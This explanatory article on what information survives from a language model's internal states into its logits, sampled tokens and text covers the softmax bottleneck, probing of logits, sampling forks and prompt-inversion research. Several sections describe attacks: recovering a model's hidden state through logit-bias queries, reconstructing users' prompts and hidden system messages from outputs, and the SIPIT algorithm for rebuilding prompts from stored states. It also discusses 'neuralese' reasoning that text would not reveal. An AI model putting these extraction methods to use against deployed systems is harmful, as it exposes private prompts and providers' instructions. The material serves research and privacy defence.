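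Godey and Artzi measured how much of the gradient is lost in five model families, including Llama 3 and Qwen 3. The part that W_U removes was 95% to 99% as long as the whole gradient. The removed and surviving parts are at right angles, so by Pythagoras's theorem the surviving part was about 14% to 31% as long as the whole, not 1% to 5%. These percentages alone don't show that training suffers, because the removed part corresponds to changes in the logits that no change in the state could produce with the current W_U.

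Their training experiments are more informative. They trained eight models with the same layers and about two billion parameters each, but forced the final state through a narrower channel of 32 to 4,096 numbers before scoring the tokens. The model with the widest channel needed only a sixteenth as much text to reach the final loss (error in predicting the next token) of the model with the narrowest. But a channel of 32 numbers is much narrower than any in ordinary use, and the average benchmark score differed by only 0.55 points between the models with channels of 2,048 and 4,096. A narrow channel also restricts what the model can express, so this experiment can't distinguish between the two explanations.

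A model can fail to learn something that its output layer can easily express. Godey and Artzi showed this with an invented language in which every text repeats a single symbol. Two numbers per state would be enough to represent the language, and they gave a small transformer 576. The trained model repeated its starting symbol correctly in the sample they show when the vocabulary had 16,384 symbols, but it produced a jumble when the vocabulary had 131,072, and no learning rate they tried fixed the problem. Rarer symbols probably explain part of the difficulty, because they kept the amount of training text fixed, which made each symbol 128 times rarer in the largest vocabulary than in the smallest, which had 1,024.

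Zucchet and colleagues also attribute much of the problem to learning. In their simplified model of the output layer, storing an even split among k tokens takes about k times as much capacity as storing a single answer, and learning it is initially k times slower. Izzo found that models do surprisingly badly on common passages that have many possible continuations. If so, the scores are most reliable when the text allows few continuations, and less reliable when they show many moderately likely tokens.

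Opinion remains divided, and *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) still counts limited expressiveness as a practical handicap. According to Godey and Artzi, averaging several softmaxes addresses that handicap but not the loss of gradient, because the feedback still has to pass through a state of the same size. Xue, Yamaguchi and Aletras (2026) use a different output layer in *MultiHashFormer*, identifying each token by a short sequence of codes instead of giving it its own row. Their model with about a billion parameters beat a standard one of similar size on eight of ten benchmarks. They designed it mainly to save parameters, though, so we can't tell from its success whether the bottleneck was limiting the standard model. Most models still use one row per token and a single softmax.

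### Patterns across whole continuations

The bottleneck concerns predictions of one token at a time. In *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*, Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025) asked whether a model's predictions about longer continuations are also built from a limited number of patterns. They collected about 10,000 beginnings of texts, or "histories", and 10,000 possible continuations, or "futures", mainly from Wikipedia. They attached every future to every history and recorded the model's logits for 50 likely next tokens. Each row of the resulting matrix contains the logits for one history combined with each of the futures.

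The architecture does not force this matrix to have a low rank. The logits for any single future have a rank of at most d, but each future could add up to d patterns unrelated to those of the others, so the rank could keep growing as more futures are included.

To find how many patterns matter, Golowich and colleagues calculated the matrix's singular values, which measure the strength of its independent patterns. The strength of the i-th strongest pattern fell roughly in proportion to i^(−α). If α is above one half, a fixed number of patterns can approximate the matrix to any chosen accuracy, however large the matrix grows, but if α is below one half, the number needed for high accuracy grows in proportion to the matrix's size. OLMo-7b, an open model with seven billion parameters, had an exponent of about 0.536, and most of the other trained models were also slightly above one half. A smaller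 OLMo model had an exponent of 0.374 before any training, so the structure comes from training rather than the transformer design.

An exponent of 0.536 is just above the threshold, and the exponent tends to fall slightly as the matrix gets larger. Even at 0.536, the guarantee is weak. By the paper's formula, the error bound shrinks in proportion to the number of patterns raised to the power −0.036, so halving the bound would take roughly 200 million times as many patterns. The finding is evidence that the predictions share a lot of structure, but it doesn't prove that a small set of numbers captures them.

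The shared structure is strong enough to be used to generate text. Golowich and colleagues approximated the row for one history, the target, as a weighted sum of the rows for other histories. They then generated a continuation of the target without running the model on the target at this stage. At each step, they ran the model on the other histories, each followed by the tokens generated so far, summed the logits using the same weights, and sampled the next token from the result. In tests on 50 targets, generating 15 tokens at a time, this method came closer to the model's real predictions than the same model did when given only the last five tokens.

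The method still worked to some extent when they shuffled the tokens of the other histories into nonsense. One target described a radio station in Stuart, Oklahoma, and a continuation produced from nonsense texts mentioned broadcasts to Tulsa, which is also in Oklahoma. They did need the target to find the weights, because they had to run the model on it with many different futures attached. When they calculated the weights from only the next-token logits, the first generated token was good but the later ones soon went wrong. So two texts can have similar next-token scores and still lead the model to continue them differently.

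## How much of the final state is left in the logits, and how much in the chosen word?

At each step, a language model converts its final state into a score for every token in its vocabulary, which loses very little information. The program then picks one token to add to the text, and the text does not record the scores.

### Working back from the scores

In the four-word example, "cat" had a probability of 0.515, "dog" 0.401, and "car" and "the" 0.042 each. Suppose someone has these probabilities, with enough decimal places, and the unembedding matrix W_U, but not the normalised state (a, b). The log-probability of "cat" is 0.25 higher than that of "dog" and 2.5 higher than that of "car". These differences are the same as the differences between the logits, which are 2a for "cat", 1.5a + 0.5b for "dog" and −a + b for "car". So

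0.5a − 0.5b = 0.25

3a − b = 2.5

The only solution is a = 1 and b = 0.5, which is exactly the state the example started from.

Recovering a state of d numbers takes d such equations, which require d + 1 probabilities. For Llama-2-7B, 4,097 of the 32,000 probabilities would be enough, as long as none of the equations follows from the others. The remaining 27,903 add no information because all 32,000 are computed from the same 4,096 numbers, which is also the cause of the softmax bottleneck.

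Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues (2025), in *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions*, proved a similar result for an outsider who doesn't have W_U. The outsider can't solve for a and b, but knows 0.5a − 0.5b and 3a − b, which contain the same information. In general, the log-probabilities give the state up to an unknown linear transformation. In practice, the researchers used about 100 more tokens than the minimum and chose them at random, because some tokens have nearly dependent rows and so give nearly redundant equations.

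Normalisation has already removed the length of the original state, so it can't be recovered from the logits. If the program has divided the logits by an unknown temperature, the equations give the state only up to a scale factor. Rounded probabilities give only an approximation of the state.

The larger obstacle is that most services don't show thousands of probabilities. A user who sees only the top 20 gets just 19 equations. But some services have let users add a bonus to the logit of any token, and Nazir and colleagues describe how to exploit this. In the four-word example, "car" overtakes "cat" once its bonus exceeds 2.5, so a user can measure the difference between the two logits by trying different bonuses. Recovering GPT-3.5 Turbo's state would take around 4,600 log-probabilities, based on an estimate of the state's size, compared with 100,277 for the whole vocabulary. Some providers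 have blocked this method by removing the bonus option.

### What one word leaves

If the program always takes the top token, the output "cat" shows only that "cat" had the highest logit. The state (3, −2) gives logits of 6, 3.5, −5 and 2, so it also ranks "cat" first, although it would make "the" far more likely than "car". The state (1, −0.5), which has the same length as the original, ranks "cat" first too, as does every state whose direction falls within a wedge of about 108 degrees. If the program draws at random, the output doesn't even show that "cat" had the highest logit, because states outside the wedge sometimes produce "cat" too.

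We can measure the loss in bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. A choice among four tokens conveys at most two bits. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the ceiling is

log₂(100,000) ≈ 16.6 bits

This calculation comes from the forecasting scenario AI 2027, which *An idea for avoiding neuralese architectures* quotes at length. According to the scenario, 16.6 bits is about the size of a single number in the state, and the state has thousands. At 16 bits each, 4,096 numbers take up 65,536 bits. Holding that much in text would take nearly 4,000 tokens, each carrying the maximum 16.6 bits.

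Both figures measure capacity, however, and the actual content is smaller. A state of 65,536 bits needn't hold that much useful information, because tiny changes to its numbers may make no difference to the model, and many of the numbers may vary together. The LessWrong post *13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs* raises the possibility that tokens divide the space of states "into bins that we care about", in which case the discarded detail would be superfluous. The post also gives a reply, paraphrased from Eric Drexler, that it would be strange if the best language for machines that can use vectors consisted of tokens for human "mouth noises".

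The model loses less information than the reader does when a word is chosen, because later positions can still access much of the earlier computation through attention. The token is a bottleneck for results that have to get from the last layer back to the first.

A token, for its part, rarely gets near 16.6 bits, because that would require every token in the vocabulary to be equally likely. The average information in a draw is the entropy of the distribution:

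H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + … + p_V log₂ p_V)

The entropy in the four-word example is about 1.4 bits, out of a possible two. In *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) calculated the entropy at more than a million positions in Qwen3-8B's written reasoning on competition mathematics problems. It was below 0.01 at about half the positions and above 0.672 at only 20%. They don't state the base of their logarithm, but even if they used natural logarithms, 0.672 is slightly less than one bit.

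So at four positions out of five, a reader who had the earlier text and could predict as well as the model would learn less than one bit from the next token. The reader would learn which token was drawn but nothing new about the state, which fixes only the probabilities.

Some researchers have tried to avoid this loss. Quanta Magazine (2025) describes Coconut, a modified GPT-2 that can feed its final state directly back in as input without first reducing it to one of about 50,000 tokens. *Multiplex Thinking* (2026) takes a middle course by drawing several tokens at each step and merging them into a single vector. When the model is nearly certain, the draws are the same token and merging changes nothing. Merging preserves alternatives at uncertain positions, where choosing a single word discards the most.

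### What remains of a picture after a yes-or-no question

*What do your logits know?* (Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues, 2026), a study from Apple, examined what the scores of trained models actually contain, rather than how much they could hold. It used three models that accept images, Qwen3-VL-8B, Llama-3.2-11B and LLaVA-7B. The researchers showed each model a picture, asked whether it contained a certain object, such as a grey rubber cube, and told the model to reply in one word. The answer needs only one bit, but the picture contains much more information, so they could check how much of the rest survived at each stage.

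Most of the tests used 2,400 computer-generated scenes, each with three to ten cubes, spheres and cylinders in eight colours, two sizes and two materials. The researchers trained probes, mostly linear ones, to identify properties of the object in the question and of the other objects in the scene. One set of probes received the internal state from whichever layer worked best. Others received the output of a lens, which converts the state after each layer into scores for "yes" and "no". The rest received different numbers of final logits, from the top two upwards. The "top" tokens were a fixed set whose logits reached the highest values anywhere in the training examples.

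The table below shows the results for Qwen3-VL-8B. The first three columns show accuracy, averaged over the possible answers, and the last shows the average error in the number of background objects.

| Input to the probe | Colour | Shape | Size | Error in background count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (chance) | 0.12 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 2.00 |
| Best internal state | 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.60 |
| Lens scores for "yes" and "no" at every layer | 0.62 | 0.93 | 0.81 | 1.13 |
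| Top two logits | 0.14 | 0.37 | 0.56 | 1.78 |
| As many logits as the model has layers | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.73 | 1.51 |
| Fifteen times as many | 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.84 |
| Simulated top-20 access | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.67 | 1.55 |

The top two logits, in practice those for "yes" and "no", reveal almost nothing about the object's colour. But some 30 to 40 logits, about as many as the model has layers, reveal it nearly as well as the best internal state. The other two models show the same pattern, although Llama-3.2-11B needs more logits. Its accuracy on colour is 0.60 with one logit per layer and 0.75 with two, compared with 0.78 from the best internal state.

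As the algebra above suggests, hundreds of logits carry nearly everything that a linear probe can find in the state. Surprisingly few are needed for a property like colour.

Fedzechkina and colleagues separated the properties that the question mentioned from those it left out, because probes could pick up the mentioned ones from the wording alone. "Is there a blue sphere?", for example, already includes the colour. The mentioned properties were easier to recover, but the probes could also identify the unmentioned ones fairly accurately, using only half as many logits as the model has layers.

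Information about background objects is lost sooner. With one logit per layer, the probe's estimate of their number was off by 1.51 on average, not much better than the 2.00 from guessing. Reducing the error to 0.84 took fifteen times as many logits, and the probe still did better with the best state. The final scores therefore carry more information about the object in question but keep some about the rest of the scene.

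A test on ordinary photographs gave a similar result. The probe had to tell whether a picture contained a person when Qwen had been asked about something else, such as a bicycle. Its accuracy was 0.94 from Qwen's best state and 0.50, which is chance, from the top two logits. Accuracy rose to 0.73 with two logits per layer and 0.92 with thirteen per layer.

Some services show users the 20 highest log-probabilities at each step. To imitate this, the researchers replaced all but the top 20 scores for each question with the lowest of those 20. A probe on Qwen then identified the colour with an accuracy of 0.37 to 0.48, depending on how many tokens it tracked across questions. This is well above chance but far below the 0.84 or more from the full logits. Little information about people in the photographs remained, with accuracies of 0.52 to 0.58. An outsider would need examples with known answers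 to train such a probe. About 100 were enough to beat chance, and gains levelled off at around 5,000.

The paper also states that the top two logits reliably show whether noise has corrupted the image, which matters because noise makes the models switch from "yes" to "no". Its figures support this only weakly. A probe on the top two logits identified the type of noise with an accuracy of 0.37 for Qwen, where chance was 0.33, and about 0.5 for the other two models. When the probe used one logit per layer, its accuracy for Qwen rose to 0.90.

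Fedzechkina and colleagues warn that a user who can't see any scores could recover the same information by asking a question many times and counting the answers. This works in principle, since the frequencies approach the probabilities. But after a yes-or-no question, nearly all the probability presumably goes to variants of "yes" and "no", so estimating the chances of the 30th most likely token could take an enormous number of repetitions.

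### Recovering the prompt

Researchers can also measure what the output retains by trying to reconstruct the prompt from it. In *Language Model Inversion*, Morris and Zhao (2023) trained a system to guess a hidden prompt from the probabilities for a single next token. With Llama-2-7B, it reproduced 27% of prompts exactly. Its average score was 78 on a scale where 100 means that the guess and the prompt contain the same tokens. The probabilities for one token can therefore hold enough information to recover most of the words in a prompt.

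Nazir and colleagues improved on this by using the probabilities from a series of steps. They compressed the distribution at each step to about as many numbers as the state has, using the method described above, and trained a separate model to write out the prompt from the resulting vectors. With only one step, this did at least as well as the earlier system, which received the full distribution. That supports the claim that the compression loses nothing important.

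For the chat version of Llama-2-7B, the system recovered 24% of prompts exactly with one step and 51% with 64 steps. On requests for code, which it hadn't been trained on, it reached 60%, compared with 17% for the best earlier method.

The extra steps help partly because models tend to repeat or paraphrase what users ask. In one example, the system recovered "afraid" from the prompt when the reply reached "fear". But it also recovered "felt" at a point where the reply had only "have", so the probabilities contained information about the prompt that the words didn't show.

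Success varied a lot with the model and the prompt. Exact recovery worked for 13% of a set of conversational requests to the chat version of Llama 2 7B and 33% of a set of instructions to the newer Llama 3.1 8B. System messages, the hidden instructions that a company places before a user's text, were much harder to recover, with token scores of 34 to 38 out of 100. Nazir and colleagues attribute this to training that discourages models from revealing these messages. The results are minimums for what the logits retain, since a better reconstruction system might recover more.

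The words alone also retain a good deal of information about the prompt. For comparison, Nazir and colleagues included a method that used only the output text. It recovered 21% of the prompts to the chat model and 41% of those to the original Llama-2-7B, which has had no chat training and often repeats its prompt word for word. In later work, *An Invariant Latent Space Perspective on Language Model Inversion* (2025) describes an attempt to recover a user's prompt from a single reply and a system message from several, assuming that the attacker has a copy of the model.

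*PTP* (2026) trains a model on reversed text to predict the previous token, so that it can work backwards from a reply. It uses a looser definition of success, counting any prompt that would produce nearly the same reply. This is reasonable because different prompts can produce the same reply, and it is then impossible to tell from the reply which one the user wrote.

### How the program picks the word

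The chosen word depends on the selection rule as well as the scores. Besides temperature, programs commonly use two rules that remove unlikely tokens. Top-k sampling keeps the k most likely tokens. Top-p sampling keeps the smallest group of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. As *Neural Bayesian Sequential Routing* (2026) notes, both rules then rescale the remaining probabilities to sum to one before drawing a token.

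In the four-word example, top-k with k = 2 leaves "cat" and "dog". So does top-p with p = 0.9, since these two have a combined probability of 0.916. After rescaling, "cat" has a probability of 0.562 and "dog" 0.438, and the model can no longer produce "car" or "the".

This also limits what an observer can learn from repeated outputs. The ratio between "cat" and "dog" is unchanged, so an observer with enough samples can still estimate it and derive 0.5a − 0.5b = 0.25. But the second equation required "car", which never appears. Every state on a line satisfies the first equation, and the observer can't tell which one the model was in.

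Programs remove unlikely tokens because small risks add up. If each position has a 1% chance of producing a bad token, the chance of at least one in 100 positions is 63%.

The draw depends on a number that is not part of the model's state. Hydari and Iqbal write the output as a function of the model's probabilities and the condition of a pseudo-random number generator, a program that produces random-looking numbers from a starting value. The same word comes out every time if the text, model, settings, starting value and numerical conditions are the same. Changing only the starting value can change the word while the model's state stays identical, so an odd word in a reply may be due to chance in the draw.

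### When one word changes the rest

Once the program adds a token to the text, the model treats it like any other, however unlikely it was. A random choice at one position can therefore change everything that follows. Hydari and Iqbal give the example of a customer-support system that receives the same message twice. A small difference in the tokens might lead it to ask a clarifying question in one run and escalate the case to a human in the other.

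In *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) looked for the words at which this happens. They asked GPT-3.5 a question and recorded its answer. At each token position in the answer, they tried every alternative with a probability of at least 5%, up to ten, and had the model finish the text 30 times from each one. They then counted how often each final answer occurred. This took about a million tokens per question, so they used only 30 questions for each of seven tasks.

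One question required the model to identify an American actress born on 19 June 1972. In continuations from each of the first 33 tokens, the most common final answer was the correct one, Robin Tunney. At token 34, the model had to name the actress, and it wrote "Mia", the start of "Mia Sara", who was born in 1967. From then on, nearly every continuation ended with the wrong answer. If the token had been "Robin", the answers would have been completely different. The model's confidence in its answer was about 40% at the first token and close to 100% at the last.

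Answering a physics question, GPT-3.5 wrote a formula that evaluates to 8.9, the correct answer, but then gave the result as 9.8. For the first digit of that result, "9" had a probability of 54% and "8" had 29%. The text states 9.8 without qualification, so a reader can't tell from it how close the alternative was.

Less obvious tokens could also matter. In an arithmetic problem, the most common final answer was $3,528 if the next token was an opening bracket and $504 if it was the word "by".

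Bigelow and colleagues first tested how common such cases are by checking whether the mix of final answers changed abruptly at any point in the text the model had actually written. The share of questions with at least one abrupt change ranged from 0% for a simple coin-flip task to 63% for a task of joining the last letters of names. It was between 27% and 43% on four collections of mathematics and general-knowledge questions.

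They also estimated the chance of completing a response without drawing an alternative that would greatly change the mix of answers. This averaged 13% to 33%, depending on the task. Their threshold for a great change was high, so a shift from a 50–50 split between two answers to 85–15 would not have counted.

These figures come from an early model and a small set of questions. In the more recent *Answer-Distribution Trajectories*, Gonzàlez I Català, Bibiane-Schönlieb and colleagues (2026) examined sixteen open models on three sets of mathematics problems and one of science questions. They cut a piece of written reasoning at various points and had the model continue many times from each cut. In one example, 12 was the most common answer at first, but 18 gradually replaced it. Solutions that ended in the same answer, with similar levels of uncertainty along the way, could differ greatly in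 which answers were most common at each stage.

They also name two kinds of mismatch between the text and the probabilities. In a "stochastic miss", the written answer is wrong even though the right answer was the most likely one at the end of the reasoning. In a "fragile success", the written answer is right even though another answer was more likely at that point. In both cases the written answer differs from the one the model would usually give from that point, and a reader who sees only one run can't tell.

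### Are uncertain words the turning points?

Resampling at every position takes a lot of compute, so many researchers use entropy instead and assume that the important choices are those with several likely options. Wang and colleagues found that the tokens with the highest average entropy were often connecting words such as "wait", "however" and "thus", or words that introduce an assumption, such as "suppose". The tokens with the lowest average entropy tended to finish a word or formula already begun.

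To test whether the uncertain positions are special, they changed the temperature either at only the 20% of positions with the highest entropy or at only the other 80%. Lowering it at the uncertain positions hurt the model's scores on competition problems much more than lowering it elsewhere. Raising it at the uncertain positions did much less harm than raising it elsewhere, where a higher temperature could turn the output into nonsense. They also found that training only on the uncertain fifth of tokens worked as well as training on all of them for an 8-billion-parameter model, and better for a 32-billion-parameter one.

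This shows that the uncertain positions matter as a group, but not that each one is a turning point. In the four-word example, "cat" and "dog" are almost equally likely, but the choice could easily have no effect on how the story ends. *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning* (2025) identified the phrases that set the plan of a solution and compared them with the high-entropy tokens. Most planning tokens had high entropy, but fewer than 10% of high-entropy tokens were part of a plan. Many of the others were places where the model could have phrased the same step differently.

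Papamichalis and Ruane (2026), in *What Does Chain-of-Thought Entropy Measure?*, argue that the entropy of a next-token distribution combines uncertainty about whether a connective comes next, which connective it would be, and what the content will be. They construct an example in which one position has higher total entropy than another but only a sixteenth of its uncertainty about content. In their measurements, connectives and formatting made up 26% to 41% of the highest-entropy fifth of positions in models with extra training on mathematics or on another model's reasoning, but at most 3% in GPT-2 and Pythia.

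Connectives such as "wait" and "thus" do tend to precede different content, though. In one reasoning model, Papamichalis and Ruane found that the choice of connective carried 0.81 nats, or about 1.2 bits, of information about the next content word.

A more direct test is whether a token changes the chance of a correct answer. *Reasoning with Sampling* (2026) describes how the developers of the model Phi-4 searched for such "pivotal tokens", and how a study of failed mathematical solutions found "critical tokens" whose replacement often made the answer correct. *Demystifying Entropy-based Selection for Chain-of-Thought Compression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) concludes that there is still no consensus on whether high entropy marks a real fork in the reasoning or only the model's uncertainty. Entropy can narrow the search for decisive words, but resampling gives better evidence that a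 particular word was decisive.

### One text, several token sequences

The last loss occurs when the program joins the tokens back into text, which can hide where one token ended and the next began. Llama-2-7B has tokens for "cats", "ca" and "ts", so a reader who sees "cats" can't tell whether the model produced one token or two. *Decoding-Free Sampling Strategies for LLM Marginalization* (2025) illustrates the options in Llama 2 with the word "sample", which could have up to 32 tokenizations if every possible piece of it were in the vocabulary. The number of possible tokenizations grows exponentially with the length of the text.

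A tokenizer always splits the same text in the same way. Models are mostly trained on this standard version, but they can generate others. The total probability of a text is the sum of the probabilities of all its tokenizations. Computing that sum exactly is infeasible in general, so researchers estimate it by sampling. In *Should you marginalize over possible tokenizations?*, Chirkova, Kruszewski and colleagues (2023) found that counting only the standard version changed the logarithm of the probability by no more than 0.5% in most cases, and by more for texts with long, complex words. *Where is the signal in tokenization space?* (2024) likewise reports that the standard version has nearly the same probability as the text as a whole.

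The ambiguity is therefore small for a short passage of ordinary prose, but it can build up in a long one, because half a per cent of a large logarithm can correspond to a substantial share of the probability.

Models also cope well with unusual tokenizations in their input, according to *Broken Tokens?* (2025), so the two versions of "cats" would probably lead to similar replies. But they have different embeddings, take up different numbers of positions, and produce different internal states. Rerunning a conversation exactly therefore requires its token IDs as well as its text.

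## Can the internal states be rebuilt from the tokens?

Anyone who has a model's parameters and the exact tokens of a text can recompute every internal state the model had while processing it. A forward pass is deterministic, so the same parameters and tokens produce the same vectors. The only randomness is in sampling tokens, and the token sequence records each result. An investigator can therefore replay a conversation without the random number generator's seed.

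The replay takes a single forward pass over the finished text. The state at the tenth token depends only on the first ten tokens, so it is the same whether the text stops there or continues for another thousand tokens.

### Removing the cache

The key-value cache stores numbers that never appear in the text, but each of the six open models that Qasim and colleagues tested produced the same 30 tokens with and without it. They asked the models, which had 135 million to 4 billion parameters, to explain why the sky is blue. Decoding was greedy, meaning that the program always took the top token. Without the cache, the models had to process the whole text again for every new token, so generation took 1.7 to 3.8 times as long.

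The recomputed keys and values matched the cached ones bit for bit in every layer with ordinary attention. This result is consistent with the earlier point that the cache adds no information to the states, but the test was small, covering one prompt on one computer.

In another experiment, the researchers ran the smallest model on a question about the capital of Australia and copied its states after one of its 30 layers into a run on a question about the language of France. Whichever layer they chose, the second run answered "Canberra" with exactly the same probabilities as the first, so nothing outside the copied states affected the answer.

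### What can go wrong in a replay

Computers round numbers after each operation, so the order of operations can change the result. Suppose a computer that keeps three significant digits adds 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, and the same happens when it adds the other 4. If it starts with 4 + 4, it gets 8, and then 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. Different chips, different software and even the number of requests a server handles at once can change the order of the additions in a forward pass. The match that Qasim and colleagues found holds only if both computations use the same order.

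These differences are usually tiny, but they can change which of two nearly tied tokens the model picks, and the rest of the text may then change completely. Someone who regenerates a reply from the prompt may therefore get different text. Feeding in the original reply's tokens avoids this because the text is already fixed. The recomputed states will then normally be close to the originals, though they may not be identical.

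The replay also has to perform the same operations as the original run. Qasim and colleagues tried a second cache-free method, which recomputed the keys and values layer by layer. It gave identical results on five of the models, but on Gemma 3-4B it cut accuracy in a multiple-choice test from 49.2% to 25.0%, about the level of guessing. In 29 of Gemma's 34 layers, attention covers only a window of recent tokens, and the method did not account for those layers' special handling of positions.

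Investigators often don't have the exact tokens. They can't tell from the visible text whether "cats" was one token or two, and a chat transcript may leave out a company's system message or the model's written reasoning. Each omission changes the rebuilt states at later positions. Outsiders can't rebuild the states of a model like GPT-5 at all, because they don't have its parameters.

### Different prompts lead to different states

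Recomputation goes from tokens to states. In *Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) studied the opposite direction, whether the tokens can be recovered from a state. They proved that, with probability one, a transformer is injective, meaning that different prompts always lead to different final states at the last token.

The theorem covers only the vectors that actual prompts produce, which are finite in number and scattered through a space with thousands of dimensions. It can therefore hold even though many steps in a transformer discard information, as normalisation does with a vector's length. The blog post *Language models are injective and hence invertible*, which borrows the paper's title, comments that it would be more surprising if several prompts landed on the same point than if none did.

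The proof treats the parameters as the variable. Take two prompts, s and s′, and let r(s; θ) be the final state for prompt s in a model with parameters θ. The squared distance between the two states is

D(θ) = ‖r(s; θ) − r(s′; θ)‖²

and the prompts collide if D(θ) = 0. Every operation in the model is real-analytic, which means that it is extremely smooth: near any point, a power series reproduces it exactly. D is then real-analytic too. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume, like a few points on a line or a curve on a sheet of paper.

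Suppose a model had a single parameter θ and two prompts gave the states θ² and 2θ. These states are equal only if θ is 0 or 2, and a θ picked at random from a continuous range has zero probability of being 0 or 2.

To show that D is not zero everywhere, we need only one choice of parameters that gives the two prompts different final states. If the prompts differ in the last token, we can switch off the layers' updates, so that the final state is that token's embedding plus a vector for its position. If they differ earlier, we can set an attention head to copy information from the first token that differs. The vocabulary and the maximum length are finite, so there are finitely many pairs of prompts, and their collision sets together still have no volume.

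This shows that a model with random parameters is injective, but training then changes the parameters. Nikolaou and colleagues proved that a step of gradient descent, the basic form of the standard training procedure, can distort the space of parameters but can't turn a region with positive volume into a set with zero volume. So after any finite number of steps, the probability of a collision is still zero.

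The theorem allows deliberately built exceptions. For example, if an engineer gives two tokens identical embeddings, swapping one for the other doesn't change any internal state.

### Looking for collisions

Nikolaou and colleagues also looked for collisions in trained models. They took 100,000 passages from Wikipedia, other web text and computer code, recorded the state at each passage's last token, and compared every pair, about five billion. They found no pair closer than 0.000001, their threshold for a collision. The closest pair in Llama-3.1-8B was 0.001 apart after the first layer and 0.620 apart after the last.

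They then selected the ten prompts with the closest states and added every token in the vocabulary to each, one at a time. For Gemma 3-1B, this produced more than 343 billion pairs, and again none collided. Prompts with close states were a sensible place to look for collisions, but the test covered a tiny share of possible prompts. The blog post calls the test a "sanity check" and notes that the threshold is somewhat arbitrary.

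### Recovering the prompt step by step

Injectivity guarantees that only one prompt fits a given state, but it doesn't provide a way to find that prompt. Nikolaou and colleagues developed an algorithm, SIPIT, to find it. SIPIT requires the model's parameters and the states at *every* position after some layer. An attacker might get these if, for example, a phone ran the first layers of a model and sent the results to a server.

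The algorithm relies on the fact that each state depends only on the tokens so far. Suppose the vocabulary consists of "cat", "dog", "car" and "the", and the hidden prompt is "the cat":

1. Run the model on each of the four words alone and compare the result with the first state. Only "the" matches.
2. Run it on "the cat", "the dog", "the car" and "the the", and compare the last state of each with the second state. Only "the cat" matches.
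3. Continue in the same way until there are no states left.

A prompt of T tokens takes at most T times V trials, where V is the size of the vocabulary. For 20 tokens in GPT-2, that is about a million. The algorithm usually needs far fewer, because it uses gradients to decide which tokens to try first. It recovered all 100 test prompts exactly, including ten made of random tokens, in an average of 28 seconds each. Trying tokens in random order also worked but took about 65 minutes per prompt.

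SIPIT still works if the error in the states is less than half the distance between the two closest candidates. It also recovered all 50 prompts from versions of Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B with parameters rounded to 4 bits, trying only about 0.2% of the vocabulary per token.

If only the last state is available, the algorithm can't start, because there is nothing to check the first token against. The theorem still implies that only one prompt fits, but GPT-2 has about 10⁹⁴ possible 20-token prompts, too many to search. Nikolaou and colleagues leave an efficient method for this case to future work.

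In *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, Słowikowski and Majewski (2026) also recovered prompts from the states at every position. Unlike SIPIT, which tests a token at every step, their method starts from an arbitrary input vector and gradually adjusts it until the model's state matches the target, passing through vectors that don't correspond to any token. It then tests the tokens whose embeddings are closest to the final vector.

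With up to 2,000 candidates per position, the gradual method recovered 66.9% of ten-token prompts to GPT-2 exactly. With more adjustment steps and up to 10,000 candidates, about a fifth of the vocabulary, it recovered 97.5%. In a direct comparison on 100 prompts, SIPIT recovered all of them at 0.65 seconds per token, while the gradual method recovered 96% at 31 seconds per token.

Most of the slower method's errors involved very common tokens such as "the", "and", "of" and the comma. Their embeddings are close together, so a slight error in the vector leads to the wrong token. Names, digits and technical terms are further apart, and the method rarely missed them. This is bad for privacy because they tend to be the sensitive parts of a text. An attacker can also tell when the method has failed, because a wrong token leaves a mismatch between the recomputed and target states.

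Nikolaou and colleagues conclude that internal states are "the prompt in disguise" and that companies should protect stored states as carefully as the text itself. This seems right when the states at every position are available. When only a single state is stored, the risk depends on methods for recovering the prompt from it, and no exact method exists yet.

### What finite precision changes

The theorem assumes that parameters and states are real numbers with unlimited decimal places. Computers store them with limited precision, so the proof no longer applies.

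Some collisions must exist. A state of 65,536 bits (4,096 numbers) can take only 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ values. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are more than 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ possible prompts of 4,000 tokens, so at least two of them must share a final state. Many current models accept much longer prompts. But nearly all possible prompts of these lengths are gibberish, and nobody is likely to find a collision by chance. SIPIT also avoids the problem because it uses one state per token, so it has more information to work with as the prompt gets longer.

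Training also departs from the theorem's assumptions. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (von Strauss, 2025) extended the theorem to every layer and to more training methods, including the popular optimiser Adam. But the proof doesn't cover clipping, which caps the size of an update, or training with low-precision numbers. Developers commonly use both, and von Strauss writes that their effect on injectivity is an open problem.

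So for real models, the evidence has to come from tests. Von Strauss found no collisions in models from the Llama 3 and Qwen families at full precision, or when he rounded the states to 8 bits. At 4 bits he found a modest number, mostly in the deeper layers. Nikolaou and colleagues had found none at 4 bits, but they rounded the parameters instead of the states. That gives a slightly different model whose states can still take a huge number of values, whereas rounding the states themselves can make two nearby states identical.

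Von Strauss also measured how far the state moves for each token that differs between two prompts. In the hardest cases, this distance was smaller for longer prompts. Long prompts may therefore be harder to tell apart in practice, even if their states are never exactly equal.

### What "invertible" does and doesn't mean

The theorem in Nikolaou and colleagues' paper is about the step from a prompt to an internal state, so two prompts with the same reply, which are easy to find, don't disprove it. "In one word, what is the capital of France?" and "In one word, which city hosted the 2024 Summer Olympics?" should both produce "Paris", but they lead to different internal states that happen to favour the same word. According to the blog post, thousands of people posted ChatGPT screenshots that supposedly disproved the paper when it was published. The post calls the paper's title either misleading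 or deliberately provocative.

The theorem therefore covers working back from a state to the model's input tokens, but not from the output "Paris" to the state that produced it, since different states can produce the same output token. Once the program adds "Paris" to the text, "Paris" becomes an input too, and the state at its position identifies it. Recomputing the state one position earlier, which produced "Paris", requires the text before it.

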